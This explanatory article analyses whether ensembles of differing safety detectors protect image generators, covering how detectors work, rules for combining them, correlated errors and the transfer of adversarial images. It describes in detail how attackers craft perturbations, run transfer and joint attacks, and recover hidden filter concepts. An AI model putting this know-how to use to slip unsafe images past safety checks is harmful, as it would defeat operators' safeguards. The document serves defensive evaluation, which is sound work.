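# Ensembles of different detectors as a safety check on generated images

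## What does an image safety check do, and why use several detectors?

Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's ChatGPT Images generate pictures from written requests. They can produce pictures their operators do not want to give users, such as pornography, gore, hate symbols, and faked scenes with real people. Many operators therefore run every finished picture through an automatic *output checker*, which withholds the ones it classifies as unsafe. An output checker contains one or more *detectors*, each of which is a single model that labels an image safe or unsafe.

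Someone can make a detector misread an image by computing the right small change to it, often one that a person would not notice. One proposed remedy is an *ensemble*, which combines the outputs of several detectors, its *members*, into one decision. The proposed ensemble is usually *heterogeneous*, meaning that its members differ in architecture, training data or the internal coordinates they use to represent images. The hope is that a change computed to fool one member will not fool the others.

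### Where the check sits

In a large commercial service, the output check is the last of several barriers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes them in order. A language model first reads the request and refuses it if it breaks policy. A second model, which handles both text and pictures, then examines everything that goes into the generator, including any picture the user has uploaded for editing. After generation, this second model performs the output check by examining the result, and the service shows the picture only if it passes.

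OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts written to elicit forbidden pictures. With one version of the generator, 77.0% of the prompts led to a safe picture, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% led to an unsafe picture that a user would have seen. The safeguards blocked far more of the prompts for sexual content, at 89.1%, while 10.4% led to a safe picture and 0.52% to an unsafe one that a user would have seen. OpenAI does not report how much of the blocking happened before generation and how much after.

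The verdict usually comes from comparing a score with a threshold. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free moderation model that returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each category of harm, plus one overall flag. An operator who sets a stricter threshold catches more unsafe pictures but also blocks more harmless ones.

All of this assumes that the operator controls the pipeline. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can switch the checker off, so output checkers matter mostly for services that generate images for their users.

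### How a detector reaches its verdict

Most detectors begin with an *encoder*, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers. The space of all such lists is the encoder's *embedding space*, and images with similar content lie close together in it. OpenAI trained CLIP, an encoder used throughout this field, on about 400 million pairs of images and captions. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder that share one embedding space, so a photograph of a dog should have an embedding close to that of the words "a photograph of a dog".

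The filter that ships with Stable Diffusion uses this property. Its developers did not document it, but Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) reconstructed it from the public code in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*. CLIP's image encoder converts the generated picture into a vector. The filter then computes the cosine similarity between that vector and 17 stored vectors, each the text embedding of a sensitive concept such as "nude". (Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and equals 1 when they point the same way.) Each concept has its own threshold, and the filter blocks the picture if any similarity exceeds its threshold. Three more vectors represent depictions of children. If the picture is close to any of these, the filter lowers all 17 thresholds.

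The method takes little compute, but it depends on which concepts the developers stored and what CLIP associates with them. All 17 concepts are sexual, so the filter lets gore through. When Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the filter blocked 8 of 15 harmless results. It blocked none when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden or "a man" in the prompt.

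Another kind of detector leaves the CLIP encoder unchanged and adds a small part trained on labelled pictures. One example is NSFW_Detector, which takes a CLIP embedding and returns a value between 0 and 1, where 1 means sexually explicit (Schuhmann, 2022, *CLIP based NSFW Detector*). A version in NVIDIA's *nemo_curator.models.nsfw* is a very small network that passes the embedding's 768 numbers through layers of 64, 512 and 256 units to produce a single score.

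Q16 also uses a frozen CLIP, but its developers trained a pair of vectors to classify the images. Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022), in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, began with the text embeddings of two ordinary sentences, one for positive and one for negative content, and adjusted both until they separated a set of labelled images as well as possible. A new image gets the label of whichever vector it is more similar to. The Stable Diffusion filter makes the same kind of comparison, but Q16's vectors were fitted to example images rather than set by words alone. The examples came from a database of pictures that 2,716 people had rated on a moral scale. Images with an average below 2.5 counted as inappropriate and images above 3.5 as counterexamples. Q16's "unsafe" label is therefore closer to "morally bad in the eyes of these raters" than to any operator's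 content policy. Its developers meant it for documenting datasets, with a person reviewing what it found.

NudeNet does not use CLIP. It has one part that classifies the whole picture as explicit or not, and another that locates body parts. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of eight detectors, reports that NudeNet's developers trained the classifier from scratch on roughly 160,000 automatically labelled images. The other part returns a label, a score and a box for each body part it finds. The example on the *NudeNet* project page lists an exposed belly with a score of 0.80 and a woman's face with 0.79. Since the labels also include covered feet and men's faces, the operator has to decide which labels count as unsafe and what minimum score to require.

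A *VLM judge* is a vision-language model (a language model that accepts pictures as well as text) used to check whether an image breaks a policy. The operator puts the question to it in words. Qu and colleagues gave three versions of the question to LLaVA, InstructBLIP and GPT-4V. The shortest asked only for "safe" or "unsafe", while the longest supplied definitions and told the model to disregard its own. The models answered in sentences, so the researchers trained a smaller language model to sort the answers into safe, unsafe and uncertain. They counted a refusal to answer as unsafe and took the majority result across the three versions. A VLM judge can cover any category the operator can describe, and changing the policy may only require rewording the question. The method was slow and expensive at the time, as GPT-4V took about 50 minutes and cost $20 for 1,000 images. OpenAI also uses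 a vision-language model for its own output check, but trained it specially for the task.

These methods are less varied than they look, because several rely on CLIP. CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* lists the filter's parent model as the same version of CLIP that NSFW_Detector uses, and Q16's public code also defaults to that version. LLaVA processes images with a CLIP encoder too. An operator could therefore install several of these detectors and still have all of them depend on one way of representing images.

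### Adversarial images and the people who make them

An *adversarial image* is an image with a small, deliberately computed change that makes a model misread it. The *perturbation budget* is the largest change allowed. Qu and colleagues state the search for such a change as an optimisation:

maximise L(θ, x + Δx, y) subject to ‖Δx‖ < ε

Here x is the original picture, Δx the change, y the correct label and θ the detector's parameters. L is the loss, a number that grows as the detector's answer moves away from the correct one, and ε is the budget. The budget often limits each colour value separately, in which case a budget of 4/255 means no value may change by more than 4 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

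An example with invented numbers shows how a tiny change to a picture can fool a detector. Suppose a detector scores pictures from 0 to 1 and blocks any that score 0.5 or above, and an unsafe picture scores 0.80. At 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values each, the picture consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose also that changing any one of them across its whole range shifts the score by 0.00015, and that increasing some numbers raises the score while increasing others lowers it. An attacker changes every number by 4/255 of its range, each in the direction that lowers the score. Together, these changes lower the score by 150,528 × 0.00015 × 4/255, or about 0.35, to 0.45, so the picture passes. Random noise of the same size would move the score by only about 0.001, because most of the effects would cancel. Real detectors do not respond linearly, but the example shows why a computed change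 is much more dangerous than an accidental one of the same size.

On a hosted service, the user has no access to the image between the generator and the checker, so they can influence its pixels only through the prompt or an uploaded image. The damage an attacker can do also depends on what they know, and there are four cases to distinguish.

The *unaware attacker* asks for unsafe pictures and accepts whatever the safety check lets through. Nobody has tuned these pictures to evade a detector, so if a detector misses an unsafe one, that is an ordinary error. OpenAI's test prompts come closest to this case.

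The *surrogate attacker* knows or guesses that a check exists but has no access to it. In a *transfer attack*, they make an image that fools *surrogates*, models they do have access to, and submit it unchanged in the hope that it also fools the hidden detector.

The *query attacker* can submit pictures and see whether the service passes or blocks each one. They learn very little from a single result, and if the service has several barriers, they may not know which one blocked the picture. Because they can learn much more from thousands of results, the operator has a reason to limit attempts and suspend suspicious accounts.

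The *full-knowledge attacker* has a copy of every member of the ensemble and knows the rule that combines them. This attacker can mount a *joint attack*, which looks for one change that works against all members at once. Full knowledge is the natural assumption for an ensemble built from public tools, since anyone can download the Stable Diffusion filter, Q16, NSFW_Detector and NudeNet, though it may seem far-fetched for a commercial service. Partial secrecy doesn't give much protection. Stable Diffusion's developers published only the vectors of their 17 concepts and withheld the words, but Rando and colleagues recovered 15 of them exactly by trying candidates. They cite the old rule of computer security that a system should not rely on the secrecy of its parts.

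### Coverage and resistance

Operators may run several detectors for two separate reasons. One is coverage, since detectors specialise and a group of them recognises more kinds of unsafe content than any one alone. The other is resistance to attack, since an attacker who fools one detector may still fail to fool the rest.

Most combinations in use are meant to cover more kinds of unsafe content. Qu and colleagues sorted unsafe content into 11 categories and found that Q16 covers nine of them, but not sexual content, while NudeNet covers only sexual content. Researchers therefore often run the two together under an *any-flag rule*, which blocks an image if at least one detector flags it as unsafe, though Qu and colleagues thought the pair's accuracy still needed improvement. In *From Seed to Harvest*, Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) likewise chose NudeNet, the Stable Diffusion filter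 and Q16 for their combined range when they assessed more than 138,000 generated images, and the three flagged very different shares of them. Deployed systems also combine detectors. For its video generator Sora 2, OpenAI uses classifiers for child sexual abuse material together with a more general model that reasons about policy.

An ensemble can cover many kinds of unsafe image and still be no harder to fool than a single detector. Suppose an attacker submits a violent picture to Q16 and NudeNet under the any-flag rule. NudeNet would pass it anyway because it contains no nudity, so the attacker only has to fool Q16. The ensemble adds resistance only if at least two detectors catch the unaltered picture and the change that fools one of them fails against another. Choosing detectors with complementary specialities is sensible for coverage, but it tends to reduce that overlap.

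Researchers disagree about whether an ensemble of different detectors resists attack. Supporters argue that a model's weaknesses depend on how its developers built and trained it, so different detectors should have different blind spots, and an attacker limited to small changes would have to find one that fools them all. Critics reply that models of different design may learn similar features and fail on the same images. An attacker who knows every member can also optimise against all of them at once, as researchers did in 2017 when they broke several combinations of weak defences. The answer therefore depends largely on which attacker the operator has in mind. An ensemble could stop most images computed on a surrogate model and still fail against an attack optimised on all its members. In both cases, its value depends on how often a single change fools several members and how much harder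 each added member makes it to find such a change.

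## How much should several detectors help, on paper?

The benefit of an ensemble depends partly on the rule for combining the detectors' verdicts. The simplest calculation of that benefit assumes that the detectors err independently. It gives impressive figures, but they are far too optimistic if the detectors' errors are even modestly correlated.

### Rules for combining detectors

Under the any-flag rule, one flag is enough to block an image, so an attacker has to fool every member. Majority vote blocks an image if more than half the members flag it, so an attacker facing three members needs to fool only two. An operator worried about blocking harmless images could also require every member to flag an image, but then an attacker needs to fool only one. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), a study of spam filters, defines the same three rules and calls them minority, majority and consensus.

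These rules use each member's yes or no and discard the score behind it. *Score averaging* instead compares the mean of the members' scores with one threshold. *Using a Classifier Ensemble for Proactive Quality Monitoring and Control* (2018) proposes it for factory quality control because a vote loses information. With averaging, the number of members an attacker must fool is not fixed. If three detectors give an unsafe picture scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the threshold is 0.5, a change that lowers only the first score, to 0.1, reduces the mean from 0.7 to 0.47. The picture passes, although two of the three members would still flag it. Averaging can also help the operator. Scores of 0.95, 0.45 and 0.45 have a mean of 0.62, so the checker blocks a picture that a majority vote would pass.

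A *cascade* runs the members one after another, usually starting with the one that needs the least computing time. If each image continues until a member flags it, the verdicts are the same as under the any-flag rule, and the operator saves computing time only on blocked images. The operator can save much more by letting the first detector pass images it scores as clearly safe and sending only the doubtful ones to a slow VLM judge. An attacker then needs to fool only the first detector, because the judge never receives the images it passes.

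### Three detectors with independent errors

Suppose an operator has three detectors, each of which misses 10% of attacked images (unsafe pictures altered to evade detection) and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. These figures, and those calculated from them below, are hypothetical. If the detectors' errors are also independent, so that one detector's miss doesn't help predict whether another will miss the same image, the probabilities multiply.

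| Rule | Members to fool | Attacked images missed | Safe images wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 1 | 10% | 2% |
| Any-flag | 3 | 0.1³ = 0.1% | 1 − 0.98³ = 5.9% |
| Majority vote | 2 | 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% | 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ = 0.12% |
| All must flag | 1 | 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% | 0.02³ = 0.0008% |

The *joint miss rate* is the share of unsafe images that every member passes as safe, which is also the miss rate of the any-flag rule. Here it is a hundredth of a single detector's miss rate. However, the any-flag rule raises nearly three times as many false alarms, since one mistaken member is enough to block a safe picture. Majority vote produces fewer misses and fewer false alarms than a single detector, but it reduces misses much less than the any-flag rule does.

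### Comparing at the same false-alarm rate

The any-flag rule catches more partly because it accepts more false alarms, and a single detector that accepted more would also catch more. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) points out that operators run text-moderation models at a small false-positive rate to avoid blocking harmless traffic. The useful comparison is therefore how much each system catches at the same false-alarm rate.

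To keep the any-flag ensemble's overall false-alarm rate at 2%, the operator needs a rate *a* for each member such that 1 − (1 − *a*)³ = 0.02, which gives about 0.67%. This requires raising each member's threshold, so each member misses more attacked images. The size of the increase depends on how the scores are distributed. If the scores of safe and attacked images both follow bell curves of the same width, each member's miss rate rises from 10% to about 19%, and the joint miss rate becomes about 0.7%. This is still far better than one detector's 10%, but it is seven times the figure in the table.

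Majority vote lets each member flag images more readily, because each can wrongly flag about 8.4% of safe images before the ensemble reaches 2%. With the same bell curves, each member then misses about 2.5% of attacked images and the majority misses about 0.19%. Majority vote looked much weaker in the table, but it misses fewer attacked images than the any-flag rule when both have the same false-alarm rate. This ranking depends on the assumed curves and on independence, and an attacker still needs to fool only two members.

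### When detectors miss the same images

Three detectors may not err independently. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) multiplies the miss rates of safeguards layered around a language model, which assumes independence, but warns that layers built from the same model family fail together.

Some limits hold however the detectors' errors are related. The joint miss rate cannot exceed the best detector's miss rate, because the best detector also misses every image that all of them miss. Its lower limit is the sum of the detectors' miss rates minus 100% for every detector but one, or zero if that result is negative. Three detectors that each miss 10% can have a joint miss rate anywhere from 0% to 10%. For three that each miss 80%, it is at least 3 × 80% − 200% = 40%. Under the any-flag rule, three detectors with false alarm rates of 2% each have a combined rate between 2%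 and 6%.

A majority vote can do worse than its individual members. Three detectors that each miss 10% make 30 wrong votes per 100 attacked images, and two wrong votes let an image through. If the wrong votes always fall in pairs, 15 images pass. Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues, in *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?*, calculated that the majority vote of three classifiers, each 90% accurate, can be right anywhere from 85% to 100% of the time, compared with 97.2% if their errors are independent. The top of the range requires classifiers that make the same errors less often than chance would produce, which Ruta and Gabrys (2002), in *A theoretical analysis of the limits of majority voting errors*, consider very unlikely in real problems.

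Overlapping errors are the more realistic worry. Suppose that some shared cause, such as a common encoder, makes all three detectors miss the same 5% of attacked images. Each still misses 10% overall, so it misses about 5.3% of the remaining images, and suppose those errors are independent. The joint miss rate is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501

or about 5%, which is fifty times the independent estimate. Separate tests of the three detectors would not reveal the difference, since each has the same miss rate as before. Nor would more detectors with the same weakness help much. A fourth would reduce misses from 5.01% to 5.00%, while raising false alarms from 5.9% to 7.8% if those remained independent. Majority vote would miss 5.8%, hardly more than the any-flag rule.

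For two members, the effect of overlap has an exact formula, which Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, apply to defences for language models:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two detectors' miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. If both miss rates are 10%, the joint miss rate is 1% + 9% × ρ. A correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles it, from 1% to 1.9%. In the shared-cause example, the correlation between any two detectors is about 0.47.

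The formula applies only if both members receive the same input. An evaluator who attacks each detector separately, with images made for that detector, learns two miss rates but not how often one image fools both. Running members in sequence can also make the calculation wrong if one of them alters what the next receives. When Alotaibi and Ahmed combined the results of individually tested safeguards, they estimated that the full stack would refuse 60% of harmless requests in their test, but the assembled stack refused 83%. Detectors that only read a finished picture avoid this problem because they don't change the picture.

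Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, converts a joint miss rate into the number of independent members that would produce it. This number is the logarithm of the joint miss rate divided by the logarithm of the geometric mean of the members' miss rates. By this measure, the three detectors with a shared cause are worth about 1.3 independent ones, though together they still miss half as many images as a single detector.

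Yang tested language models and a set of fixed text rules as safety checks on actions proposed by AI agents. Two models that each missed 10.5% of the actions they should have blocked missed 5.2% together, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. The text rules missed 13.4% alone, but the rules and one model together missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected under independence. Some pairs can therefore come close to the simple calculation, at least when no attacker adapts to them. Adding rules for cloud services cut the rule set's miss rate by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that a group of three models had missed. Improving one member of an any-flag ensemble therefore doesn't help if the others already catch the additional cases.

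Majority votes show a similar shortfall. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) combines three classifiers of speakers at council meetings, all built on one multimodal model, with accuracies of 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2%. If their errors were independent, a majority vote would be about 94.3% accurate. The measured accuracy was 87.7%, one percentage point above the best single classifier.

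### Separately written programs that failed together

Software engineers faced the same question with *N-version programming*, in which several people or teams write a program from the same specification without consulting one another, and a voting procedure takes the majority output. Projections of the method's reliability assumed that separately written programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption directly.

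Knight and Leveson asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine to write a program for a simplified anti-missile system that would analyse radar points and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students could consult any reference works but could not discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases to enter the experiment, and 27 did, nine from Virginia and 18 from Irvine. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random cases and compared their outputs with those of an extensively tested reference program.

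Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst succeeded on 99% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, while independent failures at their individual rates would have produced only about 127. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. Programs written at different universities also failed together. One Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and one Irvine program failed on all of them, where chance would have produced less than one shared failure.

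Some of the shared failures came from similar mistakes in geometry. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false at the limited precision the task required. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others and lead different people to make the same errors.

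*Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) summarises later theory, which also attributes correlated failures to inputs that are hard for every version. The same reasoning applies to detectors, even if they share no components. Suppose three detectors each miss 55% of a difficult tenth of attacked images and 5% of the rest, so that each misses 10% overall. Even if their errors are independent within each group, all three miss the same image with probability 0.1 × 0.55³ + 0.9 × 0.05³, or about 1.7%. This is about seventeen times the simple estimate of 0.1%.

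Supporters of N-version programming objected that the experiment used students, a small problem and a casual development process. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that a NASA-led group had since reached the same conclusion with programs developed by a method close to the one their critics recommended. They had never claimed that voting was useless. In their experiment, it cut the average failure rate from 0.0007 for one program to 0.00004 for a majority of three, which is roughly 17 times lower. If the programs had failed independently, their individual rates imply that the majority's rate would have been more than 600 times lower.

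In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They varied the coding tool, the underlying model and the programming language, and 48 programs passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Most of that gain came from outvoting a few very unreliable programs. The worst program failed 10,469 times alone, while the worst group of three failed 419 times, each time because at least two of its members failed together. Both experiments drew their test cases at random, whereas someone attacking an image checker can search for inputs on which its detectors fail together.

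## Why do adversarial images fool models they were not built for?

Transfer attacks often fool models that the attacker has never had access to. One influential explanation compares the directions in which small changes to an image move each model's output. Another traces those directions to patterns in the training data. Together, they suggest that some differences between detectors should reduce transfer much more than others.

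### When two models respond to the same change

In the earlier worked example, each of a picture's 150,528 numbers had a small effect on the detector's score. A list of such effects, one for each number, is called a *gradient*. The gradient of the loss points in the direction that makes the loss grow fastest, so an attacker who can make only small changes to the picture changes it in that direction. An attacker using a surrogate can compute only the surrogate's gradient, so the attack works on the hidden model only to the extent that the two models' gradients point in similar directions.

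Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, turned this idea into a formula. They assumed that the hidden model's loss changes in a straight line over small distances. They then compared how much it rises when the attacker follows the surrogate's gradient with how much it rises when the attacker follows the hidden model's own. If the budget limits the overall length of the change, the ratio is

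R = (∇ℓ̂ · ∇ℓ) / (‖∇ℓ̂‖ ‖∇ℓ‖)

Here ∇ℓ̂ is the surrogate's gradient and ∇ℓ is the hidden model's. R is their cosine similarity, the same measure that the Stable Diffusion filter uses to compare embeddings. When R is 1, the transfer attack does as much damage as an attack built on the hidden model, and when R is 0 it does almost none. If the budget limits the change to each colour value separately, the formula is slightly different but the conclusion is the same.

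Suppose that a second detector also gives the picture in the example a score of 0.80, and that each number affects its score as strongly as it affects the first detector's, but that the effects have the same sign in both detectors for only 60% of the numbers. The cosine is then 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The change that lowered the first detector's score by 0.35 lowers the second's by only 0.07, so the second detector still blocks the picture. With a budget of 4/255, the signs would have to match for more than 92% of the numbers before the picture passed both detectors. With a budget of 16/255, a match of about 61% would be enough. Adding a second detector can therefore work well against small changes but poorly against larger ones.

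A cosine of 0.2 is far larger than chance would produce, since two unrelated gradients with this many dimensions would typically have a cosine within about 0.003 of zero. Even this weak alignment is a sign that the separately trained models have learned something in common.

Besides alignment, Demontis and colleagues point to two other influences on transfer. The first is the size of the hidden model's gradient, which limits how much damage any small change can do. The second is how much the surrogate's loss would vary if the attacker retrained it on a different sample of the same data. If it varies a lot, the attack probably exploits a quirk of that one copy. In their tests on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces, simpler versions of a given type of model usually made better surrogates. An attacker therefore doesn't need a surrogate as complex as the hidden detector.

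### Where the shared directions come from

The cosine measures alignment but does not explain it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that models become vulnerable by learning patterns that really do help them classify pictures. They define a feature *f* as any number calculated from an image *x*. With the label *y* set to +1 or −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

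E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still tends to agree after an attacker has made the worst change δ that the budget allows:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Many features predict the label in ordinary pictures, but a tiny change to the picture can reverse them. Training usually rewards accuracy alone, so a model relies on these fragile features as readily as on sturdier ones such as ears or a tail. Two models trained separately on similar pictures are likely to learn many of the same fragile features, and a change that reverses those shared features will fool both models.

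Ilyas and colleagues tested whether fragile features carry real information. They took small photographs of animals and vehicles, chose a new class for each at random, and altered each photograph slightly so that a standard model assigned it to that class. They then replaced the true label with the new one, so a picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". A second model trained only on these pictures classified unaltered photographs with good accuracy. It could hardly have learned this from the visible content, because the new labels were chosen at random. The slight changes must have contained patterns that also distinguish real cats from real dogs.

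In another experiment, they rebuilt the training pictures to keep mainly the features used by an adversarially trained model. A new model trained in the ordinary way on these pictures resisted attacks fairly well. When they rebuilt the pictures from a standard model's features instead, the new model was accurate but had almost no resistance. Both results held when the new model had a different architecture from the one used to rebuild the pictures. Much of the weakness therefore comes from the data, and a different architecture can learn it too.

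This account implies that training two detectors on separate halves of one collection of pictures would add little diversity, since both halves contain the same fragile patterns. But the account is incomplete. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran had constructed adversarial images that don't rely on such patterns. Those images may exploit weaknesses specific to one model, in which case they would be less likely to fool others.

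### Measuring transfer

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured transfer between many pairs of models under stricter conditions than usual. The attacker has full access to one surrogate, but cannot combine several surrogates or send queries to the target. Each comparison used 500 images that every model involved had classified correctly before the attack, so that ordinary errors would not count as successful attacks. This selection also removes the difficult images on which different models are most likely to fail together, as the student programs did in Knight and Leveson's experiment. The measured rates may therefore be too low for images that are hard for a detector to classify even without an attack.

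Researchers commonly allow changes of up to 16/255 and count any wrong label as a success. Wang and colleagues object that changes of that size can damage a picture enough to reduce the accuracy of many models, even if the models share no particular weakness. Their main test therefore lowers the limit to 4/255. A second test keeps the 16/255 limit but counts an attack as successful only if the target model gives a specific wrong label chosen in advance. They also compare models with the same architecture but different training, which helps separate the effects of architecture and training.

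An operator has less reason to care why an attack works. If a picture altered by 16/255 is still recognisably pornographic and the output checker passes it, the check has failed, whether the detectors shared a weakness or the change degraded the picture. The results at 4/255 are better evidence about why attacks transfer, but those at 16/255 are closer to what an operator could face from an attacker who doesn't mind visible noise. The test with a chosen label is harder to apply to detectors, because a detector can misclassify an unsafe picture only as safe.

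### Different architectures

Wang and colleagues first attacked four standard classifiers of everyday objects. They built each attack on ResNet-50 and tried it on the other three, ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B. ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-B are convolutional networks, which pass small filters across the picture. ViT-B and Swin-B are transformers, which divide the picture into patches and relate the patches to one another.

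A plain attack, which follows the surrogate's gradient in repeated small steps, always fooled the surrogate, ResNet-50. It fooled the other architectures on average only 6.2% of the time at a budget of 16/255, and 2.8% at 4/255. The strongest of six attacks designed to transfer fooled them 71.9% of the time at 16/255 and 14.3% at 4/255. When the attacks had to produce a particular wrong label, the strongest attack's success at 16/255 fell to 11.7%, and no other attack exceeded 1.6%.

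At a perturbation size of 4/255, the strongest attack fooled ResNet-50 on 96.4% of images, ConvNeXt-B on 21.8%, Swin-B on 13.0% and ViT-B on 8.2%. If an attack had to fool all four classifiers to get past an ensemble of them, this one would have succeeded on at most 8.2% of images, far fewer than against ResNet-50 alone. At 16/255, that upper limit is 65.0%.

The results also depend heavily on the surrogate, which the operator cannot choose. At 16/255, the strongest attack fooled the other architectures 95.5% of the time when the researchers built it on ConvNeXt-B instead. The plain attack fooled the four standard classifiers 78.5% of the time when built on an adversarially trained Swin-B, more than twelve times its average from ResNet-50. The low figures from ResNet-50 are therefore weak evidence of how well different architectures would hold up against a better surrogate at that budget.

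Attacks can also transfer much more easily from one architecture to another than in the reverse direction. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) found that, among CLIP encoders, attacks built on convolutional networks did poorly against transformers, while attacks built on transformers could carry over to convolutional networks. Pairing a transformer detector with a convolutional one may therefore help less if the attacker has copied the transformer than if the attacker has copied the convolutional detector.

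### Ordinary and adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches a model to classify altered pictures correctly, which makes it rely less on fragile features. If those features cause transfer, an adversarially trained model and a standard one should share few weaknesses even when their architectures are identical. Wang and colleagues tested this with classifiers and with versions of CLIP. They placed each version of CLIP inside LLaVA, a vision-language model, and counted an attack as successful if it made LLaVA give a wrong answer to a question about the picture. The table gives results for the plain attack at 4/255. Its last column shows the success rate of attacks built on the tested model itself.

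| Attack built on | Tested on | Success after transfer | Success of a direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 0.4% | 32.2% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Standard ResNet-50 | 5.6% | 100% |
| Adversarially trained classifier | Adversarially trained classifier of another architecture | 5.8% on average | 14.2–42.0% |
| Standard CLIP | Adversarially trained CLIP | 0.0–0.6% | 12.8–13.8% |
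| Adversarially trained CLIP | Standard CLIP | 0.8–2.4% | 35.0% |
| Adversarially trained CLIP | Another adversarially trained CLIP | 6.0–11.8% | 12.8–13.8% |

The two ResNet-50s barely shared weaknesses. The 0.4% is low partly because the adversarially trained version is hard to fool at all, but the transferred attack still achieved only about 1% of the direct attack's success. Among adversarially trained classifiers of different architectures, transferred attacks achieved between 10% and 32% of the direct attacks' success. The overlap was even larger among the adversarially trained versions of CLIP, where some transferred attacks worked almost as well as direct ones. These versions all descend from the same CLIP architecture, which may partly explain their similarity.

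Wang and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared the models' gradients. For each picture, they marked whether increasing each colour value would raise the loss, lower it or barely change it, then calculated the cosine similarity between different models' maps of these marks. The average was near zero when either classifier was a standard one. It was consistently positive between adversarially trained classifiers, whose maps concentrated on the meaningful parts of the picture. Models that have stopped relying on fragile features seem to depend on the same remaining ones.

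They also argue that similarity between the models, rather than attack design, causes this transfer, because the plain attack did about as well among adversarially trained classifiers as the strongest specialised one (5.8% against 5.9%). But the specialised attack's design may still have helped it to transfer, since it fooled its own surrogates only 4.4% to 17.4% of the time, compared with 14.2% to 42.0% for the plain attack.

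Adversarially training every member of an ensemble makes each one harder to fool, but the attacks that do succeed against one member are more likely to succeed against the others. Most transferred attacks on these classifiers failed at 4/255, but at 16/255 the plain attack transferred 37.2% of the time on average.

*Purifiers*, another family of defence, clean a picture before the classifier receives it, for example by blurring or compressing it, or by having a diffusion model partly redraw it. Wang and colleagues placed eight purifiers, one at a time, in front of the same standard ResNet-50. An attack that ignored the purifiers succeeded between 5.0% and 32.8% of the time at 4/255. An attack built through a ninth purifier, a small diffusion model, succeeded against the other eight between 58.0% and 96.2% of the time, and always succeeded at 16/255.

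If an operator built an ensemble by putting a different purifier in front of each copy of one detector, these results suggest that the copies would often fail together. The attacker had the exact classifier used behind every purifier, which made the task easier. Wang and colleagues argue that a shared classifier doesn't make transfer inevitable, since attacks built through a simple averaging filter succeeded at most 13.2% of the time against four of the five diffusion purifiers. But they didn't test purifiers in front of different classifiers, so the results don't show how much protection that combination would give.

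The study provides limited evidence about output checkers. Wang and colleagues examined transfer only within each family of defence, and not, for example, from an adversarially trained classifier to a purifier. They also excluded systems that try to recognise and reject adversarial images, which they expect to behave like ordinary two-label classifiers. None of the models they tested classified images as safe or unsafe, so applying the results to safety detectors means assuming that such detectors behave like object classifiers.

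### Different encoders

The encoder matters particularly for output checkers because so many detectors are built on CLIP. *Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) measured how well attacks transferred between four versions of LLaVA with different encoders. One used standard CLIP, and another used FARE, a version of CLIP given a short course of adversarial training. The other two used ViT-H and ViT-G, large transformers adversarially trained on web-scale data. The researchers asked each version to describe photographs and scored the captions by how closely they matched ones written by people. A low score in the table below means the attack worked. The attack budget is 4/255.

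| Attack built on | CLIP | FARE | ViT-H | ViT-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 126.5 | 117.3 | 108.4 | 110.4 |
| CLIP | 3.0 | 117.4 | 108.6 | 110.3 |
| FARE | 88.8 | 35.4 | 107.5 | 108.2 |
| ViT-H | 123.1 | 110.2 | 73.7 | 105.4 |
| ViT-G | 122.9 | 112.0 | 101.6 | 76.8 |

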